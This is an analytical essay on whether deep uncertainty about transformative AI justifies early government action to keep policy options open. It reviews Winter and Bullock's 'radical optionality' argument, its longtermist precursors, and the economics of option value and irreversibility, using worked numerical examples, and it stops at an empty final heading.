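# Does deep uncertainty about transformative AI justify strong early action to keep policy options open?

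## The argument and what it asks for

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A single system that outperforms people at everything would qualify if the change were that large, and so would many narrower systems together. Governments that take this prospect seriously have to plan under deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the various outcomes are, or even which outcomes are possible.

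A government in that position can regulate now, or it can wait for better evidence. Some writers recommend a different course, which is to act early and forcefully to protect policy options, so that the government has more choices later. A policy option is a course of action that a government could take in the future because it will have the information, people and legal powers to do so. For example, any parliament can pass a law requiring safety tests for AI models, but testing is a real option only if officials know how to run the tests and have a right to see the models. Exercising an option means using a power that has been held in reserve, such as imposing a rule once a danger has become evident.

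Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest case for this course in *Radical Optionality*, an essay dated 20 April 2026. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI and teaches law at Cambridge, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow at the institute. The term "radical optionality" is at least a year older than their essay. Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025), the announcement of a talk by their colleague Mackenzie Arnold, uses it for a position between sceptics who think nobody knows enough to act and prescriptivists who think governments know enough to regulate today.

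### The four premises

Winter and Bullock start from four premises, which they call assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within the next ten years.
2. Profound uncertainty surrounds what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society can best capture the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology of this weight that is "dual-use", meaning that it has both peaceful and military or otherwise harmful applications, will inevitably need some degree of government oversight.
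4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build, so society cannot afford to wait until the transformative capabilities exist.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should start building that capacity at once and avoid overregulating in the meantime. The word "radical" refers to the first recommendation. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open, because they think the stakes far exceed any realistic budget. The only downside they would weigh seriously is harm to innovation.

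The argument for acting early is urgent only if transformative AI is possible within a decade. Winter and Bullock do not defend this premise; they treat it as a question that others have debated at length, and they address readers who already accept it. In a shorter restatement that July, Bullock (2026) put the horizon at "15 years or so" and offered the argument to anyone who sees even a small chance that the predictions come true. A small chance is a much weaker requirement than "a real possibility", so the argument has to rely more on the great value of a slightly better transition.

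The argument depends on the claim that institutions take years to build, because otherwise a government could wait until the danger was plain. The lead time is the time between deciding to build an institution and its being able to do its work. If an agency needs five years before it can test advanced models competently, and the evidence that convinces everybody arrives two years before the transition, a government that starts when the evidence arrives will be three years late. (These numbers are only an illustration. Winter and Bullock say "years" without giving a figure.) They expect a long lead time because expert staff are scarce, and because it takes time to set up secure channels for testing and sharing information, and legal powers that are both flexible and lawful.

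They also give reasons to expect that warning signs will come late. Technology moves faster than law can adapt, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem", and AI makes this worse because a system may have abilities that its builders do not at first know about. At some leading laboratories, current models already write most of the code for their successors, so progress in AI may speed up further progress. Institutions also tend to misjudge exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. The solar example is a fair warning about forecasters, but Winter and Bullock selected it because the forecasters guessed too low. They do acknowledge that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI research reached a plateau.

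Without the premise about oversight, the new capacity might never be needed. But that premise is in slight tension with the one about uncertainty. If nobody can say what transformative AI will be able to do, it is hard to see how anyone can say that it will inevitably call for government oversight. Winter and Bullock admit that their proposal rests on predictions that transformative AI may arrive and that it will probably be dual-use. The tension is tolerable, because one can know little about the details of a technology and still expect militaries to take an interest in anything able to remake the economy.

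If governments knew what was coming and what to do about it, there would still be a case for acting early, but it would be a case for writing the right rules now. The urgency in the argument comes from the lead time and the short horizon. Uncertainty determines the form of early action, by favouring a general ability to respond over any particular response.

None of the four premises is about the downsides of regulating too soon, so the second half of the conclusion, that governments should hold back from early restrictions, needs further support. Winter and Bullock provide it when they argue against rival views.

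### Preparation, stopping capability and restraint

Early action can affect AI developers in very different ways. Preparation gives a government more information, staff and legal powers without limiting AI development. Under President Biden, for instance, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

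Stopping capability is early action that makes it possible to slow or halt AI development later. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses such measures in *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One is to track computing power, so that the United States and China could verify a deal that would let the leading side go slower. Tracking would not itself slow development, but without it neither side would have much reason to trust the other's promises.

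Restraint slows or limits AI development or use now. A moratorium on building data centres is an example.

Winter and Bullock argue for preparation and against restraint. They consider both a data-centre moratorium and an international treaty against frontier AI development bad policy. The only measure they support beyond preparation in the narrow sense is securing AI models against theft. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. If a laboratory finds that an unreleased model has dangerous abilities, it can hold the model back until safeguards are ready, but only as long as nobody has stolen it. Once a foreign power has stolen the weights, no later decision by the laboratory or its government can reverse the theft. Security therefore preserves the option of holding a model back, but it does not enable anyone to stop the next model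 from being trained elsewhere.

Their silence on the ability to order a halt is partly deliberate. They considered recommending wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry, but left this out because a government could turn such powers against its opponents. They favour rules that take effect when a specified trigger occurs. Such a rule could in principle require a halt, but they propose none that does. This is a serious gap in a strategy whose stated purpose is to give democratic governments as many options as possible, and a reader who accepts all four premises might expect the ability to pause to be a high priority.

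### Three rival responses

Winter and Bullock set their strategy against leaving AI to the market, against a strict precautionary principle, and against detailed rules based on forecasts.

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends the market response. He argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing law and otherwise help industry to set voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock are very sympathetic to this view. They think that overregulation of nuclear energy has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear power would have prevented. But they object that nobody defends a free market in nuclear weapons, and that governments will not leave AI to the market either if it becomes as important to armies. The libertarian position is therefore reasonable for someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, but someone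 who expects AI to transform the world needs a further argument for having no oversight at all.

The comparison shows that oversight must come at some point, but not that anybody should start early. Winter and Bullock themselves think it would probably have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them. The argument against "leave it to the market until a security problem appears" again depends on the lead time, along with a guess that an alarmed and unprepared government will regulate harshly, incompetently, or both.

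A strict precautionary principle would prohibit any risky activity until its proponents prove it safe. Since every revolutionary technology carries some risk, the rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Winter and Bullock reject the strict principle because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They do not object to the milder version that the European Union endorses, in which officials weigh the disadvantages of regulating against those of not regulating.

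A more interesting version of the precautionary argument applies only to catastrophes. On this version, if a technology might end all life, even a tiny probability of that infinite loss outweighs a very probable finite gain. Winter and Bullock accept this in theory but deny that it settles anything about AI. They argue that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it, so the overall danger might not fall. They add that the benefits may be as "infinite" as the risks, since powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened. These are fair points, but they produce a stalemate, which Winter and Bullock break with the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. They candidly call this "almost equally rough" as the precautionary heuristic. Here their argument relies least on uncertainty and most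 on a prior belief. Transformative AI is by definition comparable to two earlier upheavals, so the average record of inventions is weak evidence about its effects.

Strict early rules have a practical weakness. The European approach risks producing regulation without the expertise to enforce it, as Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed in a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*. This point is stronger than the rule of thumb because it does not depend on optimism about technology. A licensing office that approves only safe systems has to be able to tell which systems are safe, so anyone who wants strict regulation has to want preparation as well.

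Forecast-based regulation, or "anticipatory governance", assumes that officials can foresee where a technology is going and write suitable rules before harm occurs. When it works, it prevents damage that later rules could only punish. Winter and Bullock think that governments have been terrible at it. Their main example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They argue that the hands-off treatment of the early internet has turned out better. Two American cases are too few to show that regulation of this kind generally fails. But Winter and Bullock also argue that once a government has committed itself to one approach, changing course is difficult. If so, a bad early rule wastes effort and also closes off some of the options that early action is meant to preserve.

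Winter and Bullock also argue that supporters of a ban who are unpersuaded by the rest of the case should still back preparation while campaigning for more, because transparency and reporting rules can pass and a treaty ban has no realistic chance in the near future. Such rules have already passed in California, New York and the European Union. Bullock concedes that someone who is confident in the benefits of restriction will find that radical optionality "does not go far enough", and claims only that such a person should prefer it to the status quo. That seems right, but it only addresses what legislatures will accept in the next few years, and not whether restraint would be justified.

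### The longtermist ancestry

The advice to keep options open when the future is uncertain appeared earlier in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be among society's chief moral priorities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of it in a 2013 paper on existential catastrophes, which he defines as the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a permanent and drastic failure of that life to achieve what it could. Bostrom argued that if we are "profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims", there is great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. Option value is the extra expected value of keeping a choice open until more is known. To preserve that ability, humanity must first avoid existential catastrophe.

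Bostrom writes about uncertainty over values, while Winter and Bullock are concerned with uncertainty over a technology and how to govern it. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is closer to Winter and Bullock's concern. He compares planning for the long term to a journey through uncharted jungle. According to a summary of the book's last chapter by the video channel A Happier World, the sensible traveller packs tools that are useful almost anywhere, prefers routes that leave many others open, and occasionally climbs a hill to see what lies ahead. MacAskill considers the danger from advanced AI one of the problems with so many unknowns that building up options and learning more should come first.

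AI was especially important in this picture because it might close options on a large scale. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation he co-founded, MacAskill said that automated research could compress a great deal of technological progress into a short time, and that control of the result could fall to one company, one country or the AI systems themselves. On this view, a society can survive and still lose its freedom to choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related argument against Bostrom's rule that altruists who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. It argues that many actions can shape the long-term future in other ways.

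In this older literature, keeping options open included restricting what people do now, as well as preparing for later. One example from the jungle chapter is shutting down coal plants quickly, partly in case civilisation collapses. MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, where his list of ways to keep options open includes slowing an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better AI systems. Countries might, for example, agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. He warns that he has not examined his suggestions deeply and that many of them may prove misguided or even harmful. Still, he considers restraint because nobody knows enough, while Winter and Bullock advise against it for the same reason.

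MacAskill also suggests that major new laws and institutions could expire unless legislators renew them, which could ease the worry about rules that are hard to undo. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. The temporary start helped to bring countries other than the United States on board. If AI rules can work the same way, an early rule need not be a lasting commitment, and regulating conflicts less with keeping options open.

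Winter and Bullock's argument does not require longtermism. Its premises concern the next ten years, and an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution would matter enormously to people alive today.

### What the premises leave open

The argument's premises establish that uncertainty is deep now, but not that it will shrink. Keeping a choice open is worthwhile only if the chooser knows more later, and the necessary knowledge may not come before the decision does. Some of it may come only from building and using the systems whose risks are in question. The premises also leave out irreversibility, which means that a step cannot be undone, or only with great difficulty. The case for early action depends a good deal on whether it is harder to reverse the mistakes of a government that held back or those of a government that stepped in.

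Governments also have to decide when to act. Winter and Bullock say that preparation will have been unnecessary if progress stalls, and that it is no longer sufficient if transformative AI is imminent and grave dangers are already visible. A government is most likely to find itself between these extremes, with alarming test results, disagreement about what they mean, and companies that object to delay. Bullock says he cannot promise that people will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, or that officials will never abuse their new powers.

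*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a philosophy thesis written in reply to Bostrom, argues that leaving a decision to later people has value only if they are both able to change course and motivated to do so for good reasons. The thesis is about humanity's choice to continue or not, but its reasoning also applies to governments. Preparation gives a future government better tests, better staff and firmer legal powers, but it may do little to make that government willing to use them well. The thesis adds that people who are wise, powerful and well coordinated are unlikely to be heading for disaster in the first place, so the option tends to be least valuable to those best placed to use it. It is less clear that this holds for AI policy, since even a wise and capable government could face a danger that someone else created.

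## Why an open choice has value

The economics behind the advice to keep options open grew out of decisions about land. Building on a wild area can destroy it for good, and often nobody yet knows what the area is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry analysed a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Analysts usually replaced each unknown benefit with its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that this practice leads planners to take irreversible steps too often, and option value is the size of the correction needed.

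### Developing or preserving land

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in a simple form. A planner can develop a tract of land now or preserve it. If she preserves it, she can choose again later, but development is permanent. She knows what the land would yield now, whether developed or preserved. She does not know what it would yield in the future, but she will find out before the later choice.

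Let D be the future benefit of developed land, P the future benefit of preserved land, and E[ ] an expected value. If the planner develops now, she gets the present benefit of development plus an expected future benefit of E[D]. If she preserves now, she gets the present benefit of preservation and later picks whichever of D and P turns out to be larger, so her expected future benefit is E[max(D, P)].

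An analyst who ignores the learning treats preservation differently. He settles the later choice today by comparing the two averages, and he credits preservation with the larger of them, max(E[D], E[P]). Both calculations give the same value for developing now, because development leaves nothing to choose later. The whole difference therefore falls on the side of preservation:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

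The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, applies this to a forest that could become farmland, where only the value of the crops is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farmland will be worth 50 and the forest either 90 or nothing, with equal chances. An analyst who compares only the averages, 50 for farmland and 45 for forest, values preservation at 50 because the forest can still be cleared later. A planner who waits to find out will keep the forest if it is worth 90 and clear it for farmland worth 50 if it is worthless, which gives an average of 70. The option value is the difference between 70 and 50, which is 20.

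Option value can never be negative. In every possible future, the larger of D and P is at least as large as either one, so its average must be at least as large as both E[D] and E[P]. Fisher derives this result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about the averages of convex functions, which applies because the maximum is a convex function. The option value is zero if the same choice would be best in every possible future. For example, if the forest were worth either 40 or nothing, the planner would clear it whatever she learned, so the information would not help her.

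The result does not depend on risk aversion, which is a preference for a certain amount over a gamble with the same average. The planner in the example maximises the average, and her plan is the riskier one, since it yields 90 or 50 while clearing the forest yields a certain 50. She gains because she makes a better choice in the future where the forest is valuable. An official can therefore accept the case for keeping options open without being especially cautious. An older concept, also called option value, does depend on risk aversion and can be positive or negative. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traces it to work by Burton Weisbrod in 1964. Arrow and Fisher called their concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from the older one.

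### Postponing an investment

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. From next year on, it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building the factory today is worth 600 on average, after costs. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen, and that plan is worth 773 in today's money. The right to postpone is worth the difference, 173.

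Fisher set out to prove that this is the same quantity as the option value of land. He put the benefits of land into Dixit and Pindyck's formulas and compared two planners. Both can either develop now or preserve the land and choose later, and each takes the better option. The first would make the later choice with full knowledge, while the second would rely on average benefits. When Fisher subtracted the second planner's result from the first's, the present benefits cancelled out, leaving E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

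In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2003) pointed out a gap in the proof. The terms cancel only if both planners preserve the land. Fisher later conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) worked out these cases in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* The main case is when a planner who expects to learn nothing would still hold off, provided both methods put the same value on holding off without learning.

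The factory does not meet that condition, because a firm that expected to learn nothing would build at once. Waiting a year would only delay its gain of 600, making it worth 545 in today's money. Learning raises the value of waiting from 545 to 773, so the land economists' option value is about 227, while Dixit and Pindyck's is 173. The two differ by roughly 55, which is the cost of the delay.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's concept measures what learning is worth to someone who has postponed, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures what postponing is worth to someone who will learn. Dixit and Pindyck's figure is the better guide to a budget, because a firm should pay no more than 173 for the right to postpone. Under both approaches, the firm should wait. This is consistent with the rule in Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical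 Investment*, that a firm should invest at once only if deferring costs more than the information from waiting is worth. Here, waiting would cost the firm 55 and gain it 227.

### The four conditions

Holding off has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision-maker will learn more before the later choice, at least one available step is hard to undo, and she can act on what she learns.

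Keeping a choice open has value only if the planner is uncertain now and could learn something before she chooses. Without uncertainty, she could make the right choice today and would not need to choose again later. If she learns nothing while she waits, her options will have the same expected values later as they do now, and she will make the same choice. The OECD chapter accordingly finds no benefit from delay when nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

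Irreversibility matters because new information is useful only if the planner can still act on it. Michael Hanemann made this point in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). As Aslaksen and Synnestvedt explain it, later information can change what the planner does only if she has preserved the forest. If she could turn farmland back into forest for free, she could develop now and restore the forest if it proved valuable, so preserving it first would have no advantage.

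Many real steps fall in between. Suppose that restoring the forest in the earlier example costs 10. A planner who develops first then gets 80 if the forest proves valuable and 50 if it does not, an average of 65. Preserving first still yields 70, but its advantage falls from 20 to 5.

The ability to act is easy to overlook in the land example because the planner is in charge throughout. If somebody else had the legal right to clear the forest, she would gain nothing from learning that it was worth 90. According to Fisher, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and the information has value only because she is free to postpone. A government may therefore gain nothing from paying to learn more if it can't act on what it learns, or from paying to keep its ability to act if it learns nothing in the meantime.

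In the land model, the planner gets both the information and the power to use it at no cost, but governments dealing with AI have to spend resources on preparation to get either. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, observe that information usually costs something and is not worth buying for more than its expected value. They also agree with critics that the case for holding off does not apply when only development itself produces the information.

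### An example with AI

A small example with invented numbers shows how the theory applies to preparation. In it, AI has a 0.2 probability of proving dangerous and a 0.8 probability of proving benign. If AI is dangerous, society loses 100 without government intervention and 20 with it. If AI is benign, society loses nothing without intervention and 30 in forgone benefits with it.

| Policy | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is benign | Expected loss |
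|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Always intervene | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Intervene only once danger is known | 20 | 0 | 4 |

A government that must choose before it learns the truth should leave AI alone, because doing so has an expected loss of 20 and the alternative has one of 28. A government that can wait for the truth and then act on it has an expected loss of only 4, so the option to wait is worth 16. If preparation adds a loss of 5 and makes this option available, the total expected loss falls from 20 to 9, so preparation is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher's measure and Dixit and Pindyck's both come to 16 in this example, because the uninformed government would hold off anyway and waiting causes no loss.

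If the government prepares but the truth does not come out in time, it still has to choose between expected losses of 20 and 28. It therefore leaves AI alone, and the 5 it spent on preparation is wasted. The same happens if it learns the truth but has no power to intervene. If there is an even chance that the truth comes out in time and, independently, an even chance that the government can then act, the chance of both is only one in four. The option is then worth 4, which is less than the 5 spent on preparation.

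The value of preparation also excludes any loss that an unprepared government would have avoided anyway. If an unprepared government would learn the truth and respond well half the time, its expected loss would be 12, and perfect preparation would save 8 rather than 16. The longer the lead time, the less an unprepared government could achieve by improvising, and the more of the 16 preparation would save.

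The probability of danger matters too. The next table keeps the losses the same and changes only the chance that AI is dangerous.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Never intervene | Always intervene | Intervene only once danger is known | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 29.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 20 | 28 | 4 | 16 |
| 30% | 30 | 27 | 6 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 90% | 90 | 21 | 18 | 3 |

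The option is worth most at about 27 per cent, where the two blind policies are equally good. It is worth little to a government that is nearly sure AI is safe, or to one that is nearly sure AI is dangerous and so should simply intervene.

Preparation at a cost of 5 is worthwhile if the chance of danger is between about 6 and 83 per cent. The lower limit falls as the potential losses grow. If the losses from dangerous AI were ten times as large, 1,000 without intervention and 200 with it, preparation would become worthwhile at a chance of about 0.6 per cent.

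The example favors preparation in several ways. The government learns the truth before any harm occurs, nothing is lost in the meantime, and there are no false alarms or missed signals. The example also assumes that early intervention is permanent. If the government could repeal its rules without loss as soon as AI proved benign, intervening now would work just as well as waiting.

### A maximum price

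The option in the main example is worth 16, so a government should spend at most 16 on it. That limit applies to all preparatory measures combined, because even a perfect option saves only 16. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of making the option work, where it would otherwise fail, is worth 0.8.

Winter and Bullock call for almost unlimited spending, arguing that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted and a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would still repay its cost a thousand times over in expectation. This is possible if the stakes are vast and the measure is cheap, and a testing agency is certainly cheap compared with an industrial revolution. But the conclusion comes from their estimate of the stakes, not from the theory of option value, and it requires the possible benefit to be large. The argument also applies mainly to money. Delays to useful AI do more harm as the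 technology becomes more valuable, so high stakes do not make them negligible.

A wild relative of corn illustrates the limit more realistically. Botanists found the plant in a remote mountain area of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, so a successful hybrid could spare farmers the cost of replanting. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) used a simplified model of the American corn market and hypothetical probabilities to estimate the value of keeping such a habitat intact until researchers knew more. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preservation would bring any benefit, with a maximum benefit of $6.82 billion.

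The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, and the option value was $0.328 billion. An analyst who ignored learning would develop the area if that offered any immediate advantage over preservation. Fisher and Hanemann's planner, who accounts for learning, would wait unless the immediate advantage exceeded $0.328 billion, in which case she would develop the area and lose the habitat.

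Arrow and Fisher had already said that an irreversible action may still be the right one. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value need not be positive, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. Quasi-option value is never negative, but preservation can still be the worse choice once the planner counts the other costs and benefits.

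Traeger gives an example in which the loss from delay can outweigh the value of learning more. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so it is worth 1 on average if it starts today. A planner who waits learns which case holds and goes ahead only in the good one. She gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, but one period later. If she values a benefit in the next period at less than two-thirds of the same benefit today, she should start at once.

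A planner who has compared all her strategies, including waiting and then choosing, has already counted option value and should not add it as a separate benefit. The OECD chapter warns against this mistake, which is common in the literature. In the AI example, comparing the expected totals, 9 with preparation and 20 without it, already includes option value, so adding 16 to the benefits of preparation would count the same gain twice.

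The theory guarantees only that option value is not negative, so its size has to be estimated from evidence, and the evidence from environmental policy is thin and mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value justified some additional conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. People implicitly wanted compensation for giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more, and this compensation came to over 75 per cent of what they would pay in total.

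The theory is clearest when the choice is all or nothing, as it is for Fisher's planner. Hanemann found that some of its conclusions change when a planner can develop any share of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examines the claim that the prospect of learning should make people more reluctant to take irreversible steps. The claim holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails if people care strongly about spreading benefits evenly over time. AI rules can vary in strength, so the prospect of better information does not automatically favour the weakest ones.

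For Arrow and Fisher, keeping the choice open generally meant restricting development to some extent. In the AI example, it means holding back from regulation. The same formula covers both cases because D can stand for any irreversible step, including a law that legislators cannot repeal or the release of a dangerous system. A government cannot work out from the algebra which of the two it should worry about more.

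## Irreversible harm and irreversible policy

The advice to avoid irreversible steps is hard to follow when both choices involve one. Pollution can permanently ruin a lake, but a rule against it may force a power company to buy filters that it cannot resell if the pollutant turns out to be harmless, which makes the money spent on them a sunk cost. Robert Pindyck, who developed the option theory of business investment with Avinash Dixit, pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) that analysts who ignore sunk costs will adopt policies too readily, and those who ignore permanent damage will adopt them too slowly.

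Uncertainty alone therefore does not settle whether a government should act. In a model by the economist Charles Kolstad, which Pindyck summarises, pollution is permanent and people gradually learn how much harm it does. If the policy has no sunk costs, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have expected. If some costs are sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

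### Acting now or in ten years

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, uses a simple example to show how the two kinds of irreversibility compete. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant each year. The pollutant builds up, although 2 per cent of the stock disappears naturally each year. Every ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the annual damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal chances, and everyone will then know which. A policy could end the emissions for good at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Pindyck discounts future amounts at 4 per cent a year.

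On average, the policy would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion in today's money. Its conventional net benefit is therefore $0.5 billion, and it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

But the government can also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage proves high. The policy would then prevent $3.75 billion of damage for $2 billion, a gain of $1.75 billion. Because there is only an even chance of high damage and the gain comes ten years late, waiting is worth $0.587 billion today. That is $0.087 billion more than adopting the policy now, even though adopting it now is also worthwhile.

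Pindyck reaches the same figure by comparing what a government gives up and gains by acting now rather than waiting. It gives up flexibility worth $1.330 billion, because a government that waits keeps its $2 billion for ten years and then has only an even chance of having to spend it. It gains $1.243 billion, of which $0.824 billion comes from preventing ten years of emissions. The other $0.419 billion comes from preventing later emissions if damage proves low, since a government that had waited would then let them continue.

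The next table shows what happens when Pindyck changes the example. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Gain from acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now, by 0.162 |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 per ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
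| Both of these changes | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait, by 0.341 |
| Repeal recovers 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now, by 0.098 |

Slower decay favours acting now because each ton emitted during the delay does harm for longer. People usually have this effect in mind when they argue that irreversible harm calls for early action.

### Why more uncertainty can favour delay

Waiting becomes much better when future damage is either $0 or $40 and the average is still $20. This result is more surprising, because the worst case is worse, which might seem to be a reason for caution.

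If damage proves high, however, the government adopts the policy whether it acts early or waits, and the policy is a mistake only if damage proves low. If low damage means $10 a ton, acting early still prevents some damage after the tenth year, but if it means zero, the government has spent $2 billion on a harmless substance. The gain from acting now falls by $0.419 billion, and the advantage of waiting grows by the same amount.

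As long as the average outcome stays the same, the value of waiting depends only on how good the good outcome is. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", adapting a "bad news principle" that Bernanke found for business investment.

This is a problem for anyone who argues straight from deep uncertainty to early restrictions on AI, but the problem depends on two assumptions that are both doubtful for AI.

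One assumption is that the average harm stays the same. When researchers discover a new way AI could do great harm, they usually have reason to raise their estimate of the average harm as well as the spread. If the high figure in Pindyck's original example rises from $30 to $50 and nothing else changes, acting now becomes better by about $0.22 billion.

The other assumption is that the policy will work as well in ten years as it would today. That is reasonable for a factory, which can stop emitting at any time, but much less so for a technology that people can copy. In the original example, acting now becomes the better choice if waiting would make the policy just 7 per cent less effective. With the wider spread of damage, the loss would have to be about 30 per cent. A government that expects to lose control while it waits therefore has to consider the bad outcome after all.

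The example also gives the planner exact probabilities, which nobody has under deep uncertainty.

### Policies that can be undone or scaled down

Pindyck also considers a policy that isn't permanent. The government can repeal it after ten years and recover part of the cost, perhaps because much of the cost is ongoing spending that stops on repeal. If repeal recovers 90 per cent of the cost, acting now is better than waiting.

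Acting now beats waiting only if repealing the policy would recover at least about three-quarters of the $2 billion. If damage proves to be $10 a ton, renewed emissions would still do $1.25 billion of harm, so the government would repeal the policy only if that recovered more than 62.5 per cent of the money. Once repeal recovers more than about three-quarters, widening the range of possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton no longer changes the answer, because the government can reverse a mistaken policy cheaply.

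Pindyck adds that firms and consumers who expect a possible repeal will delay some permanent investments, which makes more of the cost recoverable. The same would presumably hold for an AI law with an expiry date, of the kind MacAskill suggests. But such a law would be cheap to undo partly because companies had not fully adapted to it.

A government may also be able to choose how much to do. In another version of the example, each further reduction in emissions costs more than the one before. If eliminating the first ton costs $4,000, the government should wait, then cut emissions deeply or hardly at all depending on what it learns. If the first ton costs only $1,000, it should act now. Cheap first steps can therefore be worth taking at once even when expensive ones are not. This helps Winter and Bullock's case, because they favour measures they expect to cost companies very little.

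Waiting can be worth a great deal even when damage is permanent. Pindyck also built a more general model in which the pollutant never disappears, the government can act at any time, and the uncertainty never ends. With his standard figures, adopting the policy was the best choice only once its benefits were more than twice its costs.

### What is hard to undo in AI

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in AI development. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no recall will reach every copy. The copies last, like a pollutant that never decays, but the harm people can do with an old model may shrink as defences improve.

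Knowledge is also difficult to take back, because researchers publish methods, change employers and work out how competitors achieved their results. Even if a government closes a laboratory, the staff keep what they learned there.

Dependence on AI builds up more gradually. An office that hands its work to AI systems may lose the staff who knew how to do it, and its customers and suppliers may reorganise around the new arrangement. The office can in principle hire and train people again, so the dependence is reversible, but reversing it becomes more expensive over time. If a government waits ten years to restrict such systems, the restriction could be far more disruptive than it would have been at the start.

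Policy can also be partly irreversible. Companies can sink money into audits, legal advice and systems for complying with a rule, and repealing the rule ends only some of this spending. Legislatures may find the rule itself hard to amend. Some of the benefits lost under a rule also cannot be recovered. Repeal may bring a delayed medicine to market, but it cannot help the patients who died before the medicine arrived.

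The balance differs a lot between measures. A reporting requirement sinks little money, and a government that regrets it can stop asking for the reports. A general halt to AI development would sink far more. A rule that only delays the publication of weights falls between the two. If a model proves safe after a year's delay, the developer can still publish it and the loss is a year of use, but if the developer publishes first and the model proves dangerous, nobody can undo the publication. This asymmetry supports delaying publication more strongly than it supports restraint in general.

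### The case for not passing AI bills

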